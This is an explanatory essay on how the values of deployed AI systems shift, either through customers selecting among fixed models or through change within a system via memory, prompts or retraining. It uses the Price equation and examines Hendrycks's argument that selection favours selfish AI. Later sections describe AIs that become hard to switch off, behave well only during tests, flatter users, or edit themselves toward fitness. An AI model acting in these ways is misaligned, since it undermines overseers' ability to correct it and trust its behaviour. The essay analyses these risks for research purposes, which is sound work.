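# How the Values of Deployed AI Can Shift: Selection Among Unchanging Systems and Change Within Individual Systems

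## Two ways the values of AI in use can shift

The AI systems now in use, most of them chatbots and software agents built on large language models, differ in what they will do for people and what they refuse. An *AI population* is all the AI systems in use at a given time, each weighted by its share of use. The values across that population can shift in two ways. In *selection among fixed systems*, some systems gain share and others lose it without any of them changing. In *change within a system*, one system comes to act on different values because of further training, stored memory or edits to its instructions. Both can happen at once, and they can look alike from the outside.

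### One drop in refusals, two causes

Suppose a firm sells two AI models to accounting departments, whose staff sometimes ask for something improper, such as a backdated invoice. The strict model refuses 90 in 100 such requests, and the lax model refuses 40. In January the strict model handles 80% of the work, so the firm's overall refusal rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40, or 80 in 100. Over the year customers move to the lax model because it refuses them less often, and by December it handles 70% of the work. The overall rate is then 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40, or 55 in 100, even though each model would still get the same result on a test as it did in January.

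Suppose instead that the firm has a single model, which refuses 80 of every 100 improper requests. The assistant keeps notes, which the firm's software gives to the model at the start of each new session. Some record that a manager once approved a backdated invoice, or that a customer complained about a refusal. By December the model refuses only 55 in 100, the same rate as in the two-model case, though no customers have switched models. If the firm deleted the notes, the rate would return to 80. The firm with two models could not restore its rate this way and would have to win customers back to the strict model.

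### From training run to product

The story about the notes may seem odd to anyone who thinks of a model as finished software, because the model acts differently without having changed.

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which training adjusts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum conversations. In post-training, the developer uses dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the weights, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies from the Assistant and discouraging harmful ones. During training, the developer saves versions of the weights, called *checkpoints*, and eventually releases one. After release, the weights usually stay fixed, and talking to the model does not change them.

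Many machines can run the same weights at once, so the phrase "a copy of the model" is ambiguous. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, a paper on which parts of a language model might count as one mind, point out that successive steps of a single conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, while one processor may serve many conversations in parallel. It is therefore more useful to define an *instance* as the model running in one conversation, regardless of which hardware it runs on.

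An instance changes as it processes text, even though its weights do not. To produce each new token (a word or a piece of one), the model draws on stored results for all the earlier tokens, so the same weights can give very different answers after different text. Beckmann and Butlin calculate the scale of this reliance on earlier text for Llama 3 70B, a model at least 20 times smaller than the leading ones. At the 101st token, each prediction draws on 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 positions).

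Instructions and memory both work by supplying such text. Developers put standing instructions, called the "system prompt", ahead of the user's first message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company updated a system prompt to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, more conversational. *Memory* is stored text or data that a deployed system carries from one session to the next while its weights stay fixed. In ChatGPT, memory is tied to the customer's account, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list it with the account's chats, settings and subscriptions. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells users that their earlier conversations, and any background they have given about their goals and preferences, can carry over to newer models. If the accounting firm's system worked the same way, its notes could keep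 affecting refusals after the firm had retired the model that wrote them.

### What "values" means

Values here are stable tendencies in what a system does and refuses to do when aims conflict. For example, a customer might ask an assistant to backdate an invoice, though the law forbids false records. The way the assistant consistently resolves such conflicts is one of its values. A single refusal is weak evidence of a value, because the assistant may answer differently when the same request is reworded.

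The behavioural definition requires only a pattern steady enough to support a prediction. It does not imply that anything in the system has feelings or experiences. It requires even less than the view of Marks and colleagues, who think it may be fraught to attribute beliefs, goals or values to the network itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a story.

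Developers already test for patterns of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report on its October models, has sections on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive interactions with users. Tone is separate from these patterns. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…", it changed the model's manner and probably little else. An update to GPT-4o that the company withdrew on April 29, 2025 was more serious because it had led to overly agreeable responses. An assistant that flatters people instead of correcting them wrongly puts approval ahead of honesty.

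Counting refusals can't settle whether the accounting firm's assistant changed its values. Perhaps its single model always tended to defer to a manager's recorded approval, and the notes merely supplied that approval. In that case the model's values stayed the same and only its circumstances changed. But if the notes count as part of the system, the system does things in December that it would have refused in January, which most people would call a change of values. Both descriptions fit the same invoice decisions, and they differ only over whether the system includes the notes.

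### What counts as one system

If the system is the weights, the notes did not change it. This definition is natural for an engineer, since developers train, store and guard the weights, but it suits other purposes less well. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher David Chalmers denies that users are talking to the model in this sense, partly because its instances change over time while the model does not, and partly because the model's behaviour varies so wildly between contexts.

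If the system is the running instance together with its memory, then the assistant clearly did change. But a conversation can outlast the system it began with. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. Chalmers counts the whole conversation thread in such cases as one individual, whichever models take part in it. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that a new individual begins with the new model, because the dense internal connections between tokens carry much more information than the transcript does.

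The individual could also be the character that a system presents. One set of weights can support many characters, and narrow training can move a model from one to another. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks, after which it also expressed a desire to harm humans. They attribute this to a shift in the model's whole character, since a person who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious in general. Beckmann and Butlin take such findings to support the view that the same persona, appearing in many conversations with one model, could be a single individual. On that view, if an assistant went from scrupulous to compliant, one individual would have replaced another without either of them changing.

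Customers mostly go by the product name, but the same name can cover different models. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, until then the everyday model in ChatGPT, with new models called GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the product kept its name. Different models, also called GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna and released in July, stayed in use in the company's coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the August versions, distinguishes the two sets by month.

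The same report compares the new models with the one they replaced. OpenAI found no significant difference between the August Sol and GPT-5.5 Instant on most categories of forbidden content; the exceptions were gore and disallowed sexual content. Sol also did significantly worse in long simulated conversations about self-harm, although online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. These tests were deliberately hard and run without the outer safeguards that protect real users, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. They do measure what a system will and won't do under pressure, though, and on some of them "ChatGPT" behaved differently in August than it had before, even though no set of weights had changed and no user had to switch products.

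Philosophers and safety researchers have proposed many ways of drawing these boundaries. *The Pando Problem* distinguishes the single conversation, the model and the wider family of models. *Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) proposes four levels, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) recounts a scheme with six. *The Artificial Self* holds that many such boundaries are coherent. *Position*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes further and calls model identity a convention. It argues that finite testing can never establish that two systems behave alike in every case, and that examining their internals doesn't settle the question either, because quite different internal structures can compute the same function.

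To track values, it is enough to have a convention for what counts as the same system, as long as it is stated and applied consistently. The convention that separates the two routes most clearly defines a system as a model together with the instructions and memory it runs with. The system remains the same when people edit its instructions or memory, or when its developer trains the model further, and it ends when a different model replaces it. The boundary is still unclear, because nobody has fixed how much further training makes a different model. For example, OpenAI chose to call its May 2026 change to GPT-5.5 Instant an "update" and its August change a replacement.

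Changing how we count systems partway through an analysis can make change within a system look like selection among systems, or the reverse. Suppose the accounting firm's customers start sharing their note files, and the file from the most obliging assistant spreads from office to office. If we count systems by their weights, everybody uses one model whose behaviour has drifted, but if we count each assistant together with its notes, one variety has displaced the others in a population.

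### Successors

A *successor* is a new model that replaces or joins older ones and resembles them, closely or fairly distantly, through shared data, code, methods or weights. A *lineage* is a line of copies and successors descended from one system. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes two cheaper models trained with methods similar to those used for the larger GPT-6 Astra. Other related models start from the same weights but differ in their later training. In the terms of *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, they share a pre-training run but are different models by their parameters.

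Successors fit neither route neatly. Suppose the accounting firm replaces its one model, which refuses 80 times in 100, with a successor under the same brand that refuses 55 times. The old model would still refuse as often as ever if anyone ran it, so nothing changed within it. Customers didn't choose between two models on offer either, because the laxer one did not exist until the firm trained it. Training produced the new values, and the firm's decision to replace the old model spread them to every customer at once. Whether this counts as change or as the arrival of a competitor depends on whether one follows the lineage or individual models. The Price equation offers a way to keep track of both. It is an identity that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to change between parent and descendant.

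Users have some influence over these replacements. In May 2026, OpenAI said it was retiring older models "with limited usage" from ChatGPT, with 90 more days there for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5. A model that people stop using is therefore more likely to be retired, but a popular model can still be retired too. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported in November that fans were mourning that model and calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior, while GPT-6.2 was already rolling out.

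Two questions depend on distinguishing these routes. The first is whether the evolutionary arguments for selfish AI require selection among fixed systems, change within systems, or a series of successors that differ from their predecessors. The best known of these arguments is Dan Hendrycks's case that natural selection will favour AI systems over humans. The second question is which safeguards stop which route. A rule that froze every model's weights at release would prevent further training, but customers could still switch to a less strict model, and notes could still accumulate in memory.

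## Measuring how much each route contributes

The effect of freezing weights and memory depends on how much of a shift came from changes within systems and how much came from customers switching between them. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, measures each part. It applies to any collection of things that have shares and a measurable trait. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) develops one of Price's own examples, in which a shopper chooses apples. If the shopper picks only good ones, the average quality is higher in the basket than in the shop, though no apple has changed. If handling spoils apples and the shopper handles every one before choosing, the apples in the basket are also somewhat worse than they were. The equation separates the effect of choosing from the effect of handling.

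### The equation and a worked example

The usual form is:

> change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w × change in z) / mean w

The trait is z, which in the example below is a rule-keeping score, the fraction of tasks in which a system keeps to the rules. *Fitness*, w, is the rate at which people copy, adopt or keep a system relative to others. Here it is the factor by which the system's use grows, so w is 2 if use doubles and 0 if everyone drops the system. "Mean" and E both denote an average over all systems, weighted by their shares of use at the start. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the mean of w × z minus the product of their separate means. It is negative when low-scoring systems tend to grow fastest. Dividing by mean w adjusts for growth in total use.

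In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) treats the first term as a general definition of selection. He calls the second term transmission, and it covers every other source of change, including change within a system.

Suppose two systems, A and B, share a market. Over a year, B's use doubles while A's stays the same, and A's score falls by 0.1 because of what accumulates in its memory.

| System | Share at start | Score at start | w | Share at end | Score at end |
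|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.429 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.571 | 0.5 |

The mean score falls from 0.74 to about 0.629, a drop of 0.111. Mean w is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2, or 1.4. The covariance is 0.94 − 1.4 × 0.74, or −0.096. Dividing it by 1.4 gives −0.069, the part of the change due to selection. Only A contributes to the second term, which is 0.6 × 1 × (−0.1), or −0.06. Dividing that by 1.4 gives −0.043, the part due to change within A.

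The derivation in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) gives the same numbers more quickly. It multiplies each system's change in share by its old score, and each system's change in score by its new share. B takes 0.171 of the market from A, and that use moves from a score of 0.9 to 0.5, which lowers the mean by 0.171 × 0.4, or 0.069. A's score also falls by 0.1, and A still holds 0.429 of the market, which lowers the mean by another 0.429 × 0.1, or 0.043.

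Freezing every system would therefore have prevented about 38% of the fall, if customers had still moved to B at the same rate. A rule that fixed market shares but left memory alone would have prevented about 46%, since the mean would have ended at 0.68. The two percentages add up to less than 100 because customers whom the second rule kept with A would have been exposed to A's decline.

The equation tracks an average, which can change quite differently from the total. Use grew by 40% over the year, so for every 100 tasks at the start there were 140 at the end. The number that broke rules doubled, from 26 of the 100 to 52 of the 140. Duthie and Luque (2025), in *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, derive the Price equation from a more basic one that sums the trait over the whole population instead of averaging it. For harm to the public, the total is often more relevant.

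### From description to cause

The Price equation is an identity. It holds for any figures because it only rearranges the definition of an average, and some biologists consider it empty for that reason. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's advice that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told that, and that the equation likewise defines selection without predicting where it will lead. Frank called the equation a tautology in 1995, and he still defends it as a useful way of presenting the same facts.

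The equation can't be used to predict future change without further assumptions. The example gives the fitness of A and B for only one year, and the next year B might stop growing or A might win its customers back. The models covered later in this reference add such assumptions, for instance a rule for how customers respond to a system's behaviour.

A negative covariance also doesn't show that customers prefer systems that break rules, since B might have grown because it is cheaper. Frank describes a regression that predicts fitness from several traits at once, which lets an analyst estimate the effect of rule-keeping among systems with the same price. This requires data on many systems, because with only A and B, every difference between them explains B's growth equally well.

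The claim about freezing also goes beyond the identity, because it concerns a year that never happened. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) treats the split as pure algebra until someone specifies what would stay the same if one factor changed. The 38% figure depends on the assumption that A would have kept its customers if its memory had been frozen. But A may have kept them because it grew laxer. If a frozen A had lost half its use while B still doubled, the mean score would have ended at 0.609, lower than the 0.629 reached without a freeze, because the freeze would have kept A strict but sent much of the market to B.

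### Weighting by fitness

The equation's second term weights each system's change by its fitness. If an assistant's notes make it so reckless that every customer drops it, its fitness is zero and its change adds nothing to the term, however large the change was. This weighting is reasonable for someone who wants to know what users face at the end of the year, but a safety team that relied on it to learn how often memory corrupts a system would miss the worst case.

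Frank gives another version of the split that avoids this:

> change in mean z = Cov(w, later z) / mean w + E(change in z)

The second term now weights each system's change only by its share at the start. In the worked example, selection accounts for 0.051 of the fall and change within A for 0.060. The part due to change within systems rises from 38% to 54%, although the data are the same. The philosopher Samir Okasha strongly favours this version because it keeps fitness out of the second term, while Frank sees uses for both versions.

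Choosing between the two versions is easier once the question is specific. The usual version gives the amount of the shift that a freeze would have prevented (0.043), and the alternative gives the amount that fixed market shares would have prevented (0.051). Both assume that the other route would have continued unaffected. A report that says only that "memory caused 38% of the shift" doesn't show which version it used.

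### Counting systems differently

The figures also depend on what the analyst counts as a separate system. In Gardner's account, the unit of selection is whatever the analyst chooses to index.

Suppose that A is the model used by the offices that shared their note files. At the start, half of A's use is with strict notes, scoring 1.0, and half is with lax notes, scoring 0.8, so A's average is 0.9. By the end of the year every office has the lax file, and A's average has fallen to 0.8, as in the table. But if the analyst counts A with strict notes and A with lax notes as two systems, neither has changed. The strict version has gone from 30% of the whole market to nothing, the lax version has doubled its use, and the entire fall of 0.111 now counts as selection.

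Frank explains that this happens because the change in one member's average can itself be split into a selection term and a transmission term among that member's parts, and the change in each part can be split again. Price and W. D. Hamilton used this property in the 1970s to study selection among groups and within them at the same time. For AI, it means that change within a system can be selection among the system's parts.

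Under the convention adopted earlier, an office that swaps its notes still has the same system, so the change is within that system. To explain why lax notes spread, it is more useful to count the files than the systems. A rule against importing notes from other offices would have stopped the spread whichever we count, so it helps to describe a safeguard by what it physically prevents.

### Models without a clear parent

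To use the equation, an analyst has to trace everything present at the end back to something present at the start. Duthie and Luque state the condition as a closed population, one that nothing enters from outside. AI markets are open, since a company can launch a model that descends from none of those already in use. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, remove the restriction with an equation that allows any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, including none. The Price equation is a special case of theirs. Frank gives a simplified version:

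> change in mean z = (1 − p) × (the two Price terms) + p × (mean z of newcomers − old mean z)

Here p is newcomers' share of use at the end. Suppose a new model, C, enters the market alongside A and B, takes 20% of use by the end of the year and scores 0.4. The mean then falls by 0.157, to about 0.583. Selection between A and B accounts for 0.055 of this fall, change within A for 0.034 and C's entry for 0.068. C's entry contributes more than either of the original routes, and a freeze on existing systems would not have reduced its contribution.

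Exit needs no extra term, because a system that disappears has a fitness of zero and already counts in the covariance. But the equation doesn't distinguish forced retirement from customers leaving by choice, a difference that matters for policy. If all use moved from A to B, the mean would fall from 0.74 to 0.5 whether A's developer had retired it or every customer had chosen to leave. The ecologists Fox and Kerr faced a similar problem in comparing the species at two sites, and their method, which Frank reports, has separate terms for species lost and gained. An analyst of AI could likewise list forced retirements separately.

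Launches and retirements also need separate records because they are only sometimes linked. *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* makes the same point about animals moving in and out of a population, where the two flows may rise together, move in opposite directions or be unrelated. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August 2026, one decision led to both a retirement and a launch, but a start-up launching its first model has none to retire.

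An analyst using the extended equation can treat a successor model as either a descendant of the old model or a newcomer. When the accounting firm replaced its only model with a laxer one, refusals fell by 25 points. That fall goes in the transmission term if the new model counts as a descendant, or in the entry term if it counts as a newcomer. Selection contributes nothing in either case. If a model has several parents, for example because its developer trained it on the outputs of two older models, the analyst can use Frank's definitions to assign a fraction of it to each parent.

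This gives the analyst so much freedom that a careless one could make almost any route look dominant. The safest course is to publish the shares and scores along with the assumed links between old and new systems, so that others can redo the split. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) also uses the Price equation, and the same question of what counts as a descendant applies to its argument.

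### Stars and giraffes

The two terms of the equation match a distinction that the biologists Levins and Lewontin (1983) drew in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*. They call a theory of change "transformational" if the whole changes because each member goes through the same change. The universe evolves this way as each star becomes a red giant, then a white dwarf, and burns out. Lamarck's theory of evolution was also transformational, since it held that giraffes' necks grew longer because each giraffe stretched its own. In Darwin's theory, which they call "variational", members of a species differ, and the species changes as some types persist and others disappear, even if no individual changes.

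Levins and Lewontin knew of no historical process that had the variational form except the evolution of living things. Customers moving from a strict AI model to a lax one would be another such process, and Price's apples are a small-scale example.

Levins and Lewontin's distinction between changing members and changing proportions still applies to AI, but neither route has to work the way they describe. They describe transformational change as an unfolding from within, through stages in a fixed order, which the outside world can only trigger or block. But an assistant's notes come largely from its managers and customers, and could make it stricter one month and laxer the next. For variational change, they stress that new biological variants arise without regard to what the organism needs, whereas developers design new models for the customers they hope to win.

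### Sober's classroom

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the contrast with a room of children who all read at the same level. This could be because each child learned to read that well, or because the school admitted only children who had passed a reading test. The test explains why the room contains only good readers, but Sober argued that it does not explain why any particular child can read, which depends on the child's own history.

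On this view, demand for obliging software could explain why most AI in use is lax, but system B's training would explain why B itself is lax. A buyers' boycott could therefore shrink B's share without making B any stricter. Retraining could make B stricter, though buyers might still want obliging software.

Sober extended the argument to natural selection, and Birch (2012) reconstructs it in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*. In the example, each organism has one parent, and selection favours trait G over trait B. Sober argues that an organism with G would not have had B if selection had favoured B instead, because its parent, which had G, would have produced either offspring with G or no offspring. Selection therefore explains which organisms exist and how many there are, but not why each one has the traits it does.

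The philosopher Karen Neander replied that selection does more than sort finished traits. A complex trait may need many genes, and when selection makes some of them common, a later mutation is more likely to complete the set. Birch instead attacks Sober's test. He considers a dark moth with dark parents, living where predators kill every pale moth before it can breed. If the parents had been pale, they would have died young and this moth would never have existed, so it is false that it would have been pale. By Sober's test, the parents' genes would therefore be irrelevant to the moth's colour, which is absurd. Birch prefers to start with the most plausible story in which the moth is pale and then ask which actual events, possibly including selection, would have had to be different.

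Sober's point seems right for unchanging AI systems, since B was lax before anyone bought it, but it is much weaker for successors. If a developer builds each new model from the one that sold best, customers who choose B this year also decide where next year's training starts. The new model would be lax both because training made B lax and because sales led the developer to build on B. A yearly Price calculation would put the sales in one year's selection term and any further loosening in the next year's transmission term, but it would not show that the sales had led to the loosening.

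### Firms that cannot change

Sociologists have had a similar dispute about companies. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Michael Hannan and John Freeman objected to the usual assumption that firms adapt to their surroundings. Internal politics, legal barriers and money already spent on equipment make a firm slow to change. They argued that much of the variety among organisations therefore exists because some kinds are founded and survive more often than others.

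In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Hannan and Freeman added that inertia may itself be a product of selection. Customers and investors favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do, and those qualities depend on routines that are hard to alter. Similarly, a business that has built its software around one AI model may prefer a version that never changes, so demand could favour frozen systems and make selection among them more important. But buyers also pay for assistants that remember them, which favours systems that change. Hannan and Freeman's argument doesn't show which demand is stronger.

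Researchers have since applied the Price equation directly to organisations. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution in Online Communities* uses it to study how communities' rules change, and labels everything outside the selection term "stochastic", or random. That label would be misleading for AI, because the remaining term includes deliberate retraining and edits to system prompts.

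### New generations and changed minds

Public opinion can shift because people change their minds or because young people with different views replace older ones. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1965), Norman Ryder argued that this replacement is a major source of social change, since each generation encounters the world for the first time while older people are committed to what they have already learned. Demographers already had a way to separate such effects. Evelyn Kitagawa's method for comparing death rates, published in 1955, splits the difference between two rates into a part due to the mix of ages and a part due to the death rate at each age. Frank's 2026 paper shows that this method has the same algebra as the Price equation.

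Glenn Firebaugh adapted the idea to opinion surveys in *Methods for Estimating Cohort Replacement Effects* (1989). His method predicts an attitude from the year of the survey and the respondent's year of birth. The effect of survey year, multiplied by the time elapsed, estimates how much opinion shifted among people born in the same year. The effect of birth year, multiplied by the rise in the average birth year, estimates how much replacement contributed.

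An analyst could treat a model's release date like a person's year of birth and estimate how much of a shift in values came from newer models displacing older ones. The rest of the shift would be ambiguous, because customers moving between two models released in the same month would change the average for that month's releases even if neither model changed. The analyst would have to test each system repeatedly to distinguish such switching from change within a model.

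In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey used that kind of data on people, from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. If people change their minds, an answer that changes between the first and second interviews should persist in the third. If they have settled views but answer a little unpredictably, it should tend to revert. For most questions the answers fitted settled views better, though there were signs of lasting change on some prominent issues, such as gay rights.

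Stability in people is not evidence of stability in AI systems, but the three-interview design also works well for AI. If an assistant is tested in January and June, a third test in December is needed to distinguish a lasting change from a passing one. Unlike survey researchers, AI testers can also rerun the January system in December and ask it and the current system the same questions, provided the developer has kept January's weights, instructions and notes.

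## Where the argument for selfish AI finds its variation

Predicting how AI values will change requires a theory of which systems people copy and why. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, bases his theory on two premises. The first is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between countries weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape AI. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

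A system is "selfish", in the technical sense used here, if its behaviour spreads its own information, often at the expense of others. An AI's information could be its weights, its code or parts of its design. The system doesn't have to intend to be selfish. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, needs no malice to make an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. Similarly, an AI that takes over someone's job can count as selfish even if it has no notion of what a human is.

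Animals sometimes help each other, often because they are related or expect help in return. Hendrycks thinks these mechanisms would make AIs cooperate with one another and exclude humans, since humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI. He therefore also calls an AI selfish if it helps other AIs but not people.

Hendrycks uses the *Lewontin conditions*, named after Richard Lewontin, to show that natural selection will apply to AI. The conditions are variation, inheritance (which Hendrycks calls "retention") and differing fitness, and together they suffice for evolution by natural selection. The variation could come from many sources, and the ones the argument uses determine how much it depends on change within systems.

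### Sources of difference between AIs

Hendrycks mentions sources of difference throughout the paper, including in its discussion of retention and a fictional story about the future. The table sorts these sources by where the new values arise.

| Source of difference | Where the new values arise |
|---|---|
| Rival developers build different AIs | Fixed systems |
| Users give agents their own goals and looser limits | Fixed systems, or change within a system if users edit a running agent |
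| Customers fine-tune a general model, training it further for their own needs | Successors, or change within a system if the training updates one already in use |
| Companies copy a more capable rival's design | Successors |
| AIs design new AIs or create their training data | Successors |
| AIs imitate earlier AIs | Successors, or change within a system if a running agent does the imitating |
| AIs alter their own strategies and keep those that work | Change within a system |
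| AIs edit their own code, including their values | Change within a system, or successors if they edit a copy |

Much of the argument depends on the looser limits. In the story, some companies replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Hendrycks expects agents with the looser instruction to do better in general, because they have more options. Such an agent may seldom break the law, but it can do so when that would be useful and nobody would notice.

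If the accounting firm set up two assistants, one with each instruction, it would have two fixed systems running on the same weights. A manager who instead rewrote the instruction for an assistant already at work would be making a change within a single system.

Imitation is also hard to classify as either selection or change within individual systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that selection can favour fitter cultural practices as well as fitter individuals. A habit could therefore spread among running agents, as the lax note file spread between offices, changing each agent that picked it up.

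*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI does not naturally have heritable variation, because a single large model can't generate variants of itself and models trained towards a shared goal tend to become more alike. This is a good objection to the idea that AIs will diversify by themselves. It is weaker against Hendrycks, because in his account developers and customers supply most of the differences. Still, if rival companies all train for the same tests, their models may differ less than we would expect from the number of companies.

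*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a simpler version of the argument, which is that many developers will make many AI systems with different features, and competition will determine which features become common. This version doesn't require any system to change after release.

### Freezing every deployed system

To see which steps of the argument require change within individual systems, suppose regulators froze the weights, instructions and memory of every AI system in use. Customers could still switch systems, and developers could still release new ones.

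Frozen systems would still meet all three Lewontin conditions. They would differ from one another, each copy would match its original exactly, and some would attract more customers than others. They could also have the traits Hendrycks expects to raise fitness, such as being useful, merely appearing useful, or being hard to turn off. He imagines two AIs, one easy to turn off and one so integrated into daily operations that turning it off would be inconvenient. Operators are more likely to turn off the first, so the second spreads, even though neither has changed.

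Freezing would even make it easier to meet the strict form of the conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must be part of the reason why some individuals leave more information than others, and the variation must persist "without developmental bias", which roughly means that descendants don't consistently differ from their parents in one direction. Exact copies have no such bias, but AIs that learn or design their successors may have a lot. Evolution could still occur with biased change, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, but its direction would then depend on the bias as well as on what competition favours.

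Now suppose that regulators also banned new models, leaving a closed set of frozen systems. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, applies the Price equation to this kind of case, with fitness itself as the trait. If nothing mutates, the transmission term disappears, and in each generation:

> change in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness

Variance in fitness is never negative, so mean fitness rises until selection has used up that variation and only the fittest type (or types) in the original population remains. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem, which Hendrycks cites for the related point that populations adapt faster when they vary more.

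Systems A and B from the earlier example, which scored 0.9 and 0.5 for rule-keeping, show how quickly this can happen. Suppose both are frozen, and B's use doubles every year while A's stays level. Mean fitness rises by 0.17 in the first year, which is the variance of fitness (0.24) divided by its mean (1.4). B's share reaches about 96% after five years and more than 99.8% after ten. The average rule-keeping score falls towards 0.5 but can't go below it, because no system in the set scores lower.

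Hendrycks notes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. But in a closed set of frozen systems, nearly all of those generations would change nothing.

The theorem assumes that each type's fitness stays constant. In a real market, auditors might watch more closely once lax assistants became common, and A and B might then coexist or alternate as the more common type. The average score would still stay between 0.5 and 0.9 as long as each system kept its score. This limits how far values can move, but it doesn't make the outcome safe, because the closed set might already include an agent whose only rule is to avoid getting caught, and a freeze would preserve it.

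### How AI could drift far from its design

Hendrycks claims not only that selfish systems will gain share, but also that the AIs least constrained by their programmers will improve fastest and drift furthest from their intended nature, until their original design hardly matters. This second claim requires a continuing supply of new variants, because a closed set of frozen systems could not change in this way.

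New models could supply the variation even if no deployed system changes. Suppose B's developer releases a new model every year that scores 0.05 lower on rule-keeping than the last, and customers switch to it each time. After ten releases the average score would be zero, even if no model changed after its release. This drift requires developers to keep producing laxer models and customers to keep choosing them.

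Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that copies its own weight file can replicate but cannot evolve, because the copy is perfect. Hintze therefore built small language models that reproduce with errors. Each model outputs a program, its "genome", that trains a new model to output the same program. In one family line, Hintze produced 20 offspring from one model in each of three generations. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies, and the other 17 had errors that broke the program.

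Hintze then added comments, text that the computer ignores, to the genome. One harmless error in a comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's children. Random errors can therefore be heritable, though in working code they are usually fatal. In further experiments, selection improved such replicators. However, Hintze considers it technically and economically infeasible for now for large models to replicate by teaching offspring, so deliberate design by developers or AIs is a far more plausible source of variation.

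Even with a supply of new variants, selection can shape AI development only if there are alternatives to choose from. In Harris's model, AIs design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If every AI has only one possible successor, the line follows a fixed path, and its fitness can fall to zero.

Some of Hendrycks's scenarios do need change within a system. In one, an adaptive agent starts with only slight selfish tendencies. As it gains power, it finds that selfish behaviour helps it achieve its other goals, and the tendencies grow. Freezing the agent would prevent this. The scenario also does not need rival AIs, so it is a separate argument about learning rather than natural selection among AIs.

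For contrast, Hendrycks tells an optimistic story in which a trustworthy laboratory called OpenMind sells an algorithm that can learn any task. The algorithm dominates the market, and the researchers' good intentions shape most advanced AI. OpenMind has no serious competitors, so selection has few different AIs to act on. But an algorithm that keeps learning after it is sold could still move away from those intentions.

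An AI that becomes selfish after release is easy to confuse with one that hid its selfishness before release. Hendrycks compares the hidden kind to Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted more on the road. An AI that behaved well only during tests would seem to users to have changed after release. Its values would have been the same all along, so freezing the AI at release would not help.

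Hendrycks also describes "fitness convergence", which combines both routes. In this scenario, some AIs that can edit their own code alter themselves to value fitness directly and then outcompete AIs that value anything else. A freeze would stop the self-editing, but a developer could still train a successor with the same values, and that successor could spread through competition.

### What people choose to copy

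A supply of variants allows values to shift a long way, but it doesn't determine which values spread. Hendrycks says that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". But he defines selfishness by the effects of behaviour, not its motives, so this doesn't follow. Parents who feed their children spread their own genes, yet most do it out of love. If people prefer to copy AIs that seem to care about them, caring behaviour spreads an AI's information too, so an AI could be selfish in the evolutionary sense and still be consistently helpful.

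Hendrycks agrees that being useful raises an AI's fitness, but replies that appearing useful does too. People reward an AI for saying what they believe is true, so an AI that knows more than they do may gain by telling them what they expect to hear. Human judgment does have this weakness, but an AI must be able to plan and understand its own situation to keep up a pretence, and developers might be able to remove uncaring systems before they have those abilities.

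He also argues that AIs would stop cooperating with humans for mutual benefit once humans had little to offer, just as people seldom cooperate with ravens. That reply is weak while people still decide which AIs to copy, because they will copy the ones that please them. People might lose that power, and much of the disagreement over whether humans can domesticate AI is about how long they would keep it.

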